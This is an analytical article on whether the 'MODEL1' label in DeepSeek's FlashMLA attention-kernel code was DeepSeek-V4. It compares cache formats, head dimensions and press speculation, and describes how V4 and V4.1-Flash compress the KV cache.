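Data Party THU listed Engram among MODEL1's new mechanisms, citing community discussions. It guessed that Engram was a method of distributed storage or of compressing the KV cache, whereas Gülen described it as a lookup system for facts.

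The AI CERTs article presented the speculation as something found in the code. It claimed that comments in the kernels referred to both techniques and that the code had settings for mHC "unique to MODEL1". It quoted no lines and named no files to support this, and none of the other reports describes such settings. FlashMLA would also be an odd place for them, because the library computes attention, while mHC changes how information passes between layers.

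### DeepSeek's response

Gülen wrote on 21 January that DeepSeek "has not officially commented on MODEL1" or confirmed when it would release V4. He did not say that he had asked the company for comment. TechNode, GMT8 Press and AI-Radar did not mention a response or a request for one.

In early January, at least ten days before the first articles about MODEL1, Reuters asked DeepSeek to comment on The Information's report on V4. CGTN reported that the company "did not immediately respond". This does not show that DeepSeek refused to discuss the name in the code.

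Only AI CERTs described a refusal, writing that DeepSeek "declined to confirm dates when contacted". The article does not say who contacted the company, or when. The sentence follows a passage about V4's expected launch, so it probably refers to release dates, not the meaning of MODEL1. The claim may be a distorted version of the Reuters request, since a lack of response can easily be retold as a refusal.

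DeepSeek's later announcements do not appear to have used the name. The news list that DeepSeek (2026) keeps for users of its programming interface goes from V3.2, on 1 December 2025, to the V4 preview, on 24 April 2026. No title on the list mentions MODEL1, up to the latest entry on 13 November 2026. This is limited evidence, because the list covers models and services, and DeepSeek would not normally have used it to explain a label in a code library. The list also omits the release of FlashMLA in February 2025.

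DeepSeek's only visible action was to delete "MODEL1-specific" from the interface file, and PaperAgent reported no explanation for the deletion. DeepSeek would have had reason to keep quiet about the label whether it was about to launch V4 or was using the label for an experiment it might never release.

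## What could be inferred from the code in January?

The code was strong evidence that DeepSeek had designed a model with a new form of attention. It was much weaker evidence that this model was the next flagship, and it contained no launch date. Developers also guessed that MODEL1 would use "Value Vector Position Awareness", Engram and mHC. The first guess had a basis in the code, while the other two came from DeepSeek's recent papers.

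### Why MODEL1 could not be V3.2

The second model type in FlashMLA proves little on its own, because DeepSeek might have wanted a more compact way to store V3.2's cache and kept the old format for existing users. Most of the update fits that explanation. One-byte scale factors, a second cache and a variable top-k all change how software stores or selects cache entries, and V3.2 could have used any of them without new weights.

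MODEL1 was not V3.2 under another name, because its head dimension does not fit V3.2's weights. Those weights turn each token into a cached vector with a NoPE part of 512 numbers, and every head has matrices, Kᵢ and Vᵢ, sized for 512. MODEL1's NoPE part has 448. To run V3.2 in that format, DeepSeek would have had to reduce the 512 numbers to 448 and change the matrices in every layer to match. The result would be a different set of weights, and it would probably need more training to recover V3.2's quality.

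The change from 576 to 512 may also have been part of a larger change in the attention design. FlashMLA decodes MLA models without recovering each head's keys and values, in what DeepSeek calls the multi-query attention (MQA) mode. The kernel would do the same calculation for a model whose heads were designed to share one key and value from the start. PaperAgent described MODEL1's cache as a form of MLA, which the library's name also suggests, but the kernel is compatible with either design.

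### How much of the architecture was new?

*mHC*, a DeepSeek paper from December (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the design of a model's blocks, which consist of attention followed by feed-forward networks, from the design of the connections between blocks. FlashMLA covers only attention, so MODEL1 could have kept V3's feed-forward networks unchanged. Those networks consist mostly of 256 "experts", of which the model picks eight for each token.

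DeepSeek may need new kernels even when it changes only a model's attention. V3.2 needed them in September 2025, yet *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives sparse attention as the model's only architectural difference from V3.1-Terminus. TechNode's phrase "a separate model architecture" was therefore accurate for MODEL1's attention but unproven for the rest of the model.

### A revision of V3, a smaller model or a prototype?

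AI-Radar left open whether MODEL1 was an evolution of existing models. There was some evidence that it was, since MODEL1 kept V3.2's 64-number RoPE part, sparse attention and single cached vector for all heads. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that DeepSeek built sparse attention on top of MLA so that it could continue training from V3.1-Terminus. A shorter cached vector would lose much of that advantage. If MODEL1 used attention sinks, it also had to learn them in training. These changes would have been easier to make in a model trained from scratch, though DeepSeek could have converted V3.2 and called the result V3.3.

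In DeepSeek's other models, the length of the cached vectors does not depend on model size, which suggests that the shorter vector is not a sign of a smaller model. The table compares the test models of Xie and colleagues with V3 and MODEL1.

| Model | Total parameters | Heads | NoPE part | RoPE part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mHC test model | 3 billion | 16 | 512 | 64 |
| mHC test model | 9 billion | 24 | 512 | 64 |
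| mHC test model | 27 billion | 32 | 512 | 64 |
| V3 | 671 billion | 128 | 512 | 64 |
| MODEL1 | Not in the code | 64 or 128 supported | 448 | 64 |

The number of attention heads grows with model size. The sparse decoding function in Hugging Face's copy accepts only 64 or 128 heads, so a model with 32 could use it only if the serving software added empty heads. DeepSeek also wrote a Blackwell kernel, only for MODEL1, that handles 128 heads together. This suggests that at least one MODEL1 model had 128 heads, like V3. A smaller model with 64 heads could also have used the same label.

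The table is also evidence against one version of the prototype theory, that MODEL1 was a test model from DeepSeek's recent research. The mHC models have a head dimension of 576 during decoding, so FlashMLA would treat them as V32 rather than MODEL1.

The amount of engineering made it less likely, though still possible, that MODEL1 was an unpublished prototype. Xie and colleagues wrote most of their mHC kernels in TileLang, a programming framework, because it gave good speed with "minimal engineering effort". For MODEL1, DeepSeek wrote low-level kernels for two generations of GPU, Hopper and Blackwell, with a compact cache format and tests for both. DeepSeek served V3.2 on H800s, which are Hopper GPUs. Unless it also had Blackwell GPUs, the Blackwell kernels would mainly have helped other people run the model, which suggests DeepSeek expected to release the weights.

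### Could MODEL1 have been a placeholder?

MODEL1 was probably a placeholder name. V32 is a version number, whereas MODEL1 is the sort of label a programmer uses when a model has no public name yet or the company does not want to print it. But the code itself was complete. It defined every byte of the cache format, including the unused ones, and had working kernels, which are unlikely to have been written just to reserve a place for a future model.

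Even a real model may never be released to the public. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move*, an undated newsletter written before V4's release, says that DeepSeek had reportedly planned to release V4 and a reasoning model called R2 in the first half of 2025. In one account, chief executive Liang Wenfeng delayed them because he was dissatisfied with the results. But the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips and had to return to Nvidia's after repeated failures. Similar problems could have stopped MODEL1 after its kernels were ready.

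DeepSeek also sometimes revises an attention design before shipping it. It published Native Sparse Attention in February 2025, and Recode China AI describes V3.2's sparse attention as a streamlined version of it. MODEL1 could likewise have been a full-size candidate that DeepSeek later replaced.

### Was it the next flagship, and was launch near?

Data Party THU's argument that MODEL1 was V4 was weak because it relied on MODEL1 being a branch parallel to V32, and FlashMLA's branches follow cache formats, not version numbers. V3, V3.1 and V3.2 all fit the V32 branch. DeepSeek would have needed a new branch for a V3.3 with a shorter cached vector, but not for a V4 that kept V3.2's attention.

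The argument for V4 is stronger when the code is combined with other evidence. DeepSeek had called V3.2-Exp a step toward its next-generation architecture, and The Information had reported that V4 was coming. The code then showed carefully optimized kernels for a model that was probably large and whose attention did not fit V3.2. On that evidence, V4 was the best candidate. But identifying the model as V4 depended heavily on The Information's report, which relied on two anonymous sources. Without that report, the code suggested only that there was an unreleased model, probably a large one.

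DeepSeek could have been using MODEL1's kernels in training long before a release, so working kernels did not mean that launch was near. Reinforcement learning requires fast decoding because the model generates large batches of answers and then learns from their scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* puts the computing budget for this later stage of training at more than 10% of the budget for pre-training. The kernels do suggest that DeepSeek had settled the dimensions of the attention, since changing them would have meant reworking the kernels. V3.2-Exp did not help in predicting the timing, because its kernels and weights came out on the same day.

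### Value Vector Position Awareness

The phrase fits MODEL1's values, which include the RoPE part, but explanations of the feature's purpose were guesses. Recode China AI suggested that it kept compression from blurring fine positional detail in long texts. But V3.2 already stores the RoPE part separately from the compressed vector at any text length. Unlike MODEL1, it does not include position in the values.

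MODEL1 could have made use of that information. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers, so a pair v from the token at position s reaches the average rotated by an angle sθ. If the model then rotates the result back by the angle of the current token, at position t, the two rotations combine:

R(−tθ) Σₛ wₛ R(sθ) vₛ = Σₛ wₛ R((s − t)θ) vₛ

R is a rotation and wₛ is the attention weight. The output depends on how far away each token is, not on its absolute position. The next step could also give the last 64 numbers zero weight, so that they have no effect. DeepSeek might have included them only because a kernel is simpler when the whole vector serves as both key and value.

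V3's keys have 576 numbers in decoding and 192 in the library's dense prefill mode, so MODEL1's head dimension of 512 was not the return to a standard size that developers also described. Recode China AI more plausibly suggested that a power of two suits Blackwell GPUs. A vector of 512 numbers divides into eight pieces of 64, which two processing units can share equally, whereas 576 numbers make nine pieces. The same advantage could apply on Hopper, so the head dimension alone does not show which GPU DeepSeek had in mind.

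### Engram and mHC

Engram gives a model a large table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens, such as "Princess of Wales". *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in the table, adjusts their strength to fit the context, and adds them to its internal state at a few layers. The early layers then don't have to reconstruct familiar names and phrases each time.

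Engram adds its output before attention, so a FlashMLA kernel would receive queries and cache entries in the same form with or without it. Recode China AI claimed that references to Engram appeared "throughout the codebase", but the name does not appear in the sparse decoding code or in Hugging Face's copy of the parameter file. Gülen also linked Engram to contexts of more than a million tokens, but Cheng and colleagues ran their long-context tests at 32,768 tokens.

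The second cache is the closest thing in the code to Engram, as it also has its own list of entries to look up, but it is a poor match. Engram's table is fixed after training and its vectors carry no position, while the second cache uses the same format as the main one, including the RoPE part. The model also splits attention weight across the entries in both caches, whereas Engram adds its vectors directly to the model's state.

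Native Sparse Attention was a better clue. This method attends to compressed summaries of the text, selected blocks of tokens in full detail, and a sliding window of the most recent tokens. A reader could reasonably have guessed that MODEL1 kept one of these sets in the second cache. Neither Gülen nor Data Party THU mentioned that possibility.

mHC changes the residual connections, which normally add each layer's output to its input. It carries several parallel streams of information past the layers and mixes them with learned weights, under the constraint that every row and column of the mixing matrix adds up to one. This stops the mixing from amplifying the signal as it passes through many layers. In a 27-billion-parameter test, Xie and colleagues found that the largest amplification fell from nearly 3,000 without the constraint to about 1.6 with it.

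mHC has its own kernels, so FlashMLA could not confirm the guess about it either. The papers did make it the stronger of the two guesses. Xie and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's internal large-scale training supported their results, and Cheng and colleagues used mHC by default in their Engram experiments, which suggests that it was already becoming standard within the company. V4 did adopt mHC, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but nobody could have learned that from the January code.

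### What an attention kernel cannot show

The parameter file lists the kernels' inputs: the number of requests and heads, the lengths of the vectors, the entries to read, and the locations of the data in memory. These inputs don't determine the model's parameter count. Cheng and colleagues trained four models with the same attention design, each with 30 layers and 32 heads, ranging from 4.1 billion to 39.5 billion parameters. The differences in size came from the experts and the Engram tables.

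The kernels contain no training data and do not show how well a model writes code. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2, only on reasoning data and with a smaller penalty for long answers. The variant reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models can run on the same attention kernels, so evidence for V4's reported coding strength had to come from tests of the model itself.

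The code did not include the maximum length of text the model could handle. Each time the serving software calls the kernel, it passes in the number of cache blocks and the number of entries to read, so these numbers are not fixed in the kernel code. MODEL1's options were useful for long texts, but they did not show whether the model could handle 128,000 tokens or a million.

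## Was MODEL1 DeepSeek-V4?

MODEL1 was almost certainly DeepSeek-V4, though DeepSeek does not appear to have confirmed it. V4's published design has every feature that set MODEL1 apart from V3.2 in FlashMLA's code, and the programs that serve V4 call FlashMLA with the options DeepSeek added in January. The code contained little sign of V4's largest change, which cut the KV cache for very long texts to about a tenth of V3.2's.

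DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April 2026, in two sizes. According to the paper *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both accept up to one million tokens of text. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion, starting with sequences of only 4,000 tokens, so these were new models rather than conversions of V3.2.

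### Matching dimensions

| Feature | MODEL1 in FlashMLA | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Head dimension | 512 | 512 in both sizes |
| Query heads | Kernels for 64 and for 128 | 64 in Flash, 128 in Pro |
| NoPE part | First 448 numbers, FP8 | First 448 numbers, FP8 |
| RoPE part | Last 64 numbers, BF16 | Last 64 numbers, BF16 |
| Keys and values | One vector serves as both, RoPE part included | The same |
| Attention sink | Optional, one number per head | One learned number per head |
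| Second cache | Optional, with its own list of entries | Each token reads a sliding window and, in most layers, compressed entries |
| Number of entries read | Can vary | Varies with the layer and the length of the text |

The head dimension, the 448-number NoPE part and the position information in the values are the strongest evidence, because V3.2 has none of them. The last three rows are weaker evidence. V4 uses all three of those options, but V32 can use them too.

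In January, the kernels for 64 and 128 heads could have been for two models, or for one model split across several GPUs. V4 includes one model with 64 heads and one with 128. The larger, V4-Pro, also fits the "small_topk" Blackwell kernel that DeepSeek wrote only for MODEL1, since it has 128 heads and, where it selects entries, selects 1,024 per token, half as many as V3.2.

V4 also shows that MODEL1 did not use MLA. V4 has no matrices for recovering separate keys and values for each head. Its heads share one key and value by design, and each head uses the cached vector directly. PaperAgent's description of MODEL1 as a form of MLA therefore fits the kernel's arithmetic better than it fits V4. vLLM still calls its V4 code an "MLA Attention Layer".

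### The same cache entry in serving software

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the number formats but not the size of a cache entry in bytes. The size appears in *DeepseekV4*, a set of notes on the code of SGLang, another program for serving language models. It is 584 bytes, the same as for MODEL1, and is made up of the same parts. SGLang uses this format for the sliding window and for both kinds of compressed entry.

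vLLM agrees on the parts. vLLM's kernel for filling the cache splits each 512-number vector into 448 numbers in FP8 and 64 in BF16. In the FlashMLA format, vLLM stores scale factors that are powers of two and aligns the cache to multiples of 576 bytes, as DeepSeek's test code did for MODEL1. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions that DeepSeek designed the cache layout and the sparse attention kernel together, and gives the padding of blocks as an example.

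vLLM uses all of the January additions in one function call. At each decoding step, it passes FlashMLA the sliding window as the main cache, the compressed entries as extra_k_cache, an attention sink, and a separate length for each list. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, from the group behind SGLang, describes the same arrangement and credits a "refreshed FlashMLA interface". The parameter names are a little misleading, because the "main" cache supplies only the last 128 tokens and the "extra" one covers the rest of the text.

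V4's queries have 512 numbers, so by the rule in the copied code FlashMLA would run V4 as MODEL1.

The match in bytes is not fully independent evidence. vLLM and SGLang write 584-byte entries because FlashMLA's kernels require them, and vLLM can run V4 with a different cache format when it uses kernels from another library, FlashInfer. DeepSeek's paper is better evidence because it describes the model itself.

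The limit of 64 or 128 heads also turned out to come more from the kernel than from the model. If an operator splits V4-Pro across eight GPUs, each GPU has only 16 heads, so vLLM adds empty heads to make 64. LMSYS found that this padding slows decoding very little, because decoding usually spends its time reading the cache rather than doing arithmetic.

### How V4 compresses the cache

V3.2 stores one entry per token in each layer. V4 merges the entries of neighboring tokens before storing them, alternating between two methods. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) stores one entry for every four tokens and reads a selection of those entries. Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) stores one entry for every 128 tokens and reads all of the entries.

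A CSA layer starts by computing two vectors of 512 numbers for each token j, called a and b here, and a set of scores for each vector. It then builds the entry for group i from eight tokens, the four in the group and the four before it:

cᵢ = Σ (j in group i) pⱼ ⊙ aⱼ + Σ (j in group i − 1) rⱼ ⊙ bⱼ

The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies the vectors number by number. The weights p and r come from the scores, plus a learned adjustment for each position in the group. For each of the 512 numbers in the vector, the eight weights add up to one. The entry for tokens 5 to 8 also draws on tokens 1 to 4, and it can take its first number mostly from token 7 and its second mostly from token 3. Each token contributes to two entries, once through a and once through b, so there are no hard breaks between groups.

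*DeepseekV4* points out that the weights do not depend on any later token's query. The model can therefore compress a group as soon as its last token arrives, and every later token uses the same result. Before storing the compressed entry, the layer normalizes it and applies RoPE once, so all the tokens in the group share one position.

Next, the lightning indexer from V3.2 selects which entries to read. The layer compresses the indexer's own 128-number keys in the same way, so the indexer scores groups of tokens instead of single tokens. V4-Flash keeps the 512 highest-scoring entries, and V4-Pro keeps 1,024. A text of 1,048,576 tokens leaves 262,144 entries in a CSA layer, of which Pro reads one in 256.

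HCA is simpler. It computes one vector per token instead of two, and its groups of 128 tokens do not overlap. It needs no indexer, because it reduces a million tokens to only 8,192 entries.

With compression alone, a token could not attend to some of the text just before it. It can attend only to complete groups, since an entry for an unfinished group would include later tokens. In an HCA layer, token 100 would have nothing to attend to, and token 200 could not attend to anything after token 128. V4 therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed in a sliding window. Each head attends to the window and the compressed entries together, using the joint weights that FlashMLA's reference code computes for two caches.

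In V4-Pro, the 128 heads in a layer produce 512 numbers each, 65,536 in total, which the layer then has to reduce to the 7,168 that represent a token. DeepSeek splits the heads into 16 groups, reduces each group's 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and combines the results. This takes about 185 million weights per layer, compared with about 470 million for a single matrix.

V4-Pro has 61 layers. The first two use HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. V4-Flash has 43 layers, and the first two use only the sliding window. For those two layers, vLLM leaves the second cache out of the call, which it can do because DeepSeek made that cache optional.

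### Why V4 rotates its outputs back

The January code did not show what MODEL1 did with the position information in its values. V4 applies RoPE again, in reverse, to the last 64 numbers of each head's output, using the angle for the current token's position.

For example, when a token at position 1,010 attends to one at position 1,000, the value has been rotated by 1,000 steps, and rotating the output back by 1,010 leaves a rotation of minus 10 steps. The result is the same if the passage appears 5,000 tokens later. vLLM's explanation of V4 calls this property translation invariance.

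The reversal cancels only part of the position information in the values. DeepSeek's paper says explicitly that the distance between the two tokens remains, but *DeepseekV4* describes the position information as cancelled.

The paper also explains "Value Vector Position Awareness", though not as Data Party THU had guessed. According to DeepSeek, position gets into the values simply because one vector serves as both key and value, and the reverse rotation is a "countermeasure" to this.

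### From 11% to 90%

MODEL1's cache entry was 11% smaller than V3.2's. But *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens, V4-Pro's whole cache is 10% of the size of V3.2's, and V4-Flash's is 7%. Nearly all of this reduction comes from storing fewer entries, as the table shows for 61 layers and one million tokens, excluding the indexer's keys.

| Cache | Size |
|---|---|
| V3.2: 656 bytes for every token | 39.1 GiB |
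| MODEL1's format with one entry per token | 34.8 GiB |
| V4-Pro: 584 bytes for every 4 or 128 tokens | 4.4 GiB |

Nobody could have calculated the last row in January, because V4 compresses the entries before writing them to the cache. A FlashMLA kernel receives a 584-byte entry whether it represents one token or 128. The best clue was that the two caches could hold different numbers of entries per block. vLLM uses this in its compressed blocks, which each cover 256 tokens of text, or 64 entries in a CSA layer and two in an HCA layer.

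vLLM estimates 9.62 GiB for V4 and 83.9 GiB for V3.2, a factor of 8.7. Its figures are higher because they assume BF16 throughout and include the indexer's keys. They also assume 61 layers for both models, with 30 CSA and 31 HCA layers in V4, which matches Pro.

In BF16, a V3.2 entry takes 1,152 bytes and its indexer key takes 256, or 1.375 GiB per layer at this length. A V4 entry takes 1,024 bytes and its indexer key also takes 256. With one of each for every four tokens, a CSA layer takes 320 MiB. An HCA layer has no indexer and takes only 8 MiB, so the 31 HCA layers together account for less than 3% of V4's total. The estimate leaves out the sliding window, which adds only about 8 MiB for the whole model.

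vLLM adds that in practice it stores V4's entries in FP8 and its indexer keys in FP4, a format with half a byte per number, which roughly halves the 9.62 GiB. V3.2's FP8 format nearly halves its figure too, so the ratio between the models stays close to DeepSeek's 10%.

V4-Pro's computation per token falls less, to 27% of V3.2's at one million tokens. Its HCA layers read more entries than V3.2 does at that length, 8,192 compared with 2,048. Most of the saving comes from the indexer, which scores a million keys in each of 61 layers in V3.2, but about 262,000 keys in each of 30 layers in V4-Pro.

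Long texts therefore slow V4 only slightly. With SGLang on B200 GPUs, LMSYS measured 199 tokens per second after a 4,000-token text and 180 after a 900,000-token text.

### How strong is the identification?

DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly equated MODEL1 with V4. The architecture section of *DeepSeek-V4* does not use the label MODEL1, and Hugging Face's March copy of FlashMLA does not list V4 among its model types. Identifying MODEL1 as V4 is still an inference, though a strong one.

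The main alternative is that MODEL1 was an earlier candidate that had the same attention design and that DeepSeek dropped or changed before April. FlashMLA's code cannot rule this out, and DeepSeek may well have trained several versions during those months. But if they all shared V4's unusual attention design, there is little difference between calling MODEL1 V4 and calling it a draft of V4.

"V4" should also mean the family here, not one model, since the label fits both Pro and Flash.

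The name MODEL1 still appears in a library from Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker. *Source code for mate.flashmla* has an experimental prefill function for MODEL1 with settings for a compression ratio and the length of the compressed cache. Those settings fit V4's attention but not V3.2's, so Moore Threads' programmers evidently use MODEL1 for a V4-style design. The dense decoding path in the same file rejects a sink or a second cache with the message that it is "only supported for sparse MODEL1 decode". This shows how another company understood the label, but it is not confirmation from DeepSeek. vLLM's V4 modules use the model's public name instead.

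### How the January guesses turned out

| Guess in January | Outcome |
|---|---|
| MODEL1 is V4 | Very probably right |
| V4 will arrive in mid-February | Wrong, it came on 24 April |
| V4 will use mHC | Right |
| V4 will use Engram | Wrong, but V4.1-Flash has it |
| Contexts of more than a million tokens, with Engram's help | V4 reaches one million without Engram |
| The second cache holds a sliding window or compressed text | Right |
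| V4 beats Claude and GPT models at coding | Not borne out in general |

The reported release date, which came from The Information's sources and not from the code, was wrong by almost ten weeks. Linking the two stories was probably correct, but it misled some readers into taking the GitHub update as a sign of an imminent launch.

V4 uses mHC with four parallel streams between its layers. Together with the new attention, this justifies TechNode's phrase "a separate model architecture". The January code had supported that description only for attention. The feed-forward networks changed less. V4-Pro routes each token to six of 384 experts per layer, compared with eight of 256 in V3, and DeepSeek describes the other changes to these networks as minor.

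The guess about the second cache follows from DeepSeek's paper on Native Sparse Attention, but the press reports did not make it.

DeepSeek described V4's coding ability more modestly in April than The Information's sources had. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation on agent tasks, V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, both already available in January. On public agent benchmarks, it matched the leading open models and was slightly behind the best closed ones. Both accounts could be true if the January tests covered a narrower set of coding problems.

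### V4.1-Flash and the next cache format

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September as the smallest model in a new architecture family. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens in these tables at two of its 40 layers. The speculation about Engram was therefore right about DeepSeek's plans, but Engram arrived one model later than expected.

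V4.1-Flash also replaced MODEL1's format for the compressed entries. It stores them in FP4, including the RoPE part, which DeepSeek had kept in BF16 in V3.2 and V4. Each group of 16 numbers has its own one-byte scale factor. An entry of 512 numbers takes 288 bytes (256 for the numbers and 32 for the scale factors), about half of MODEL1's 584.

FP4 has only 16 values, so DeepSeek simulated the rounding during the later stages of training to let the model adapt. Range was less of a concern because the model normalizes each vector to a length of at most about √512, or 22.6, and rotation does not change the length. No number in the vector can be larger than that, and the format can represent values up to 2,688 with its scale factors. DeepSeek kept the sliding window in FP8 because it proved more sensitive to rounding.

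The rest of the saving comes from sharing entries between layers. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, only four layers write compressed entries, and later layers reuse them. This let DeepSeek compress the text itself much less, so each entry covers one or two tokens instead of the four or 128 in V4. The compressed cache, including indexer keys, takes 890 bytes per token for the whole model, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. A one-million-token text needs less than one gigabyte.

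DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its own service when it made the announcement. It said that from 14 September it would also send V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. V4's weights are still public, so anyone who runs the model on FlashMLA still needs the kernels DeepSeek wrote for MODEL1.
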